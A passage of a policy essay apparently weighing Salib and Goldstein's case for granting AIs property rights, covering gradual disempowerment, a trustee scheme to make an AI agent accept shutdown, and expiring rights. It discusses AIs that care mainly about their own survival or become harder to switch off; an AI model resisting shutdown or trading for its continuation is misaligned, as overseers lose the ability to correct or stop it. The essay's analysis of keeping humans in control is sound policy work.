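Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. The best objection they can think of is that society might pass a point after which people could no longer agree to take the rights away. They answer that people would probably want to do so only after AIs had done something very frightening, and that everyone would then unite against the AIs. This is plausible for a failed rebellion, but it is a poor answer to gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an event frightening enough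 to unite anyone.

Trade can restrain an AI that owns property only if the AI believes that people won't take that property away. That assurance conflicts with keeping people in control, because they must be able to take away anything that makes the AI dangerous.

Separating money from the power to act would reduce this conflict. Suppose the storage agent has earned $50,000 that it wants to spend on finding primes. The law could let a regulator suspend the agent's business at any time but still require a human trustee to spend the $50,000 on the search. The agent would then have something to gain by accepting shutdown, and it would never have to control the money itself. This would work for an AI that trusted the trustee and cared about primes no matter who found them, but not for one that cared mainly about its own survival.

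Legislatures could also cap what an agent may own and make its rights expire unless they renew them, as Delaware's draft does for its trial. Expiry would help because the rights would end if the legislature did nothing, whereas repealing permanent rights would require a majority to act against companies that had come to depend on them. The drawback is that an AI whose rights may lapse in three years has less reason to value future trade. This matters little now because, by Salib and Goldstein's own account, people can control today's AIs without offering them anything. It would matter more as AIs became harder to switch off, and by then a legislature might find it much more difficult to let the rights expire.
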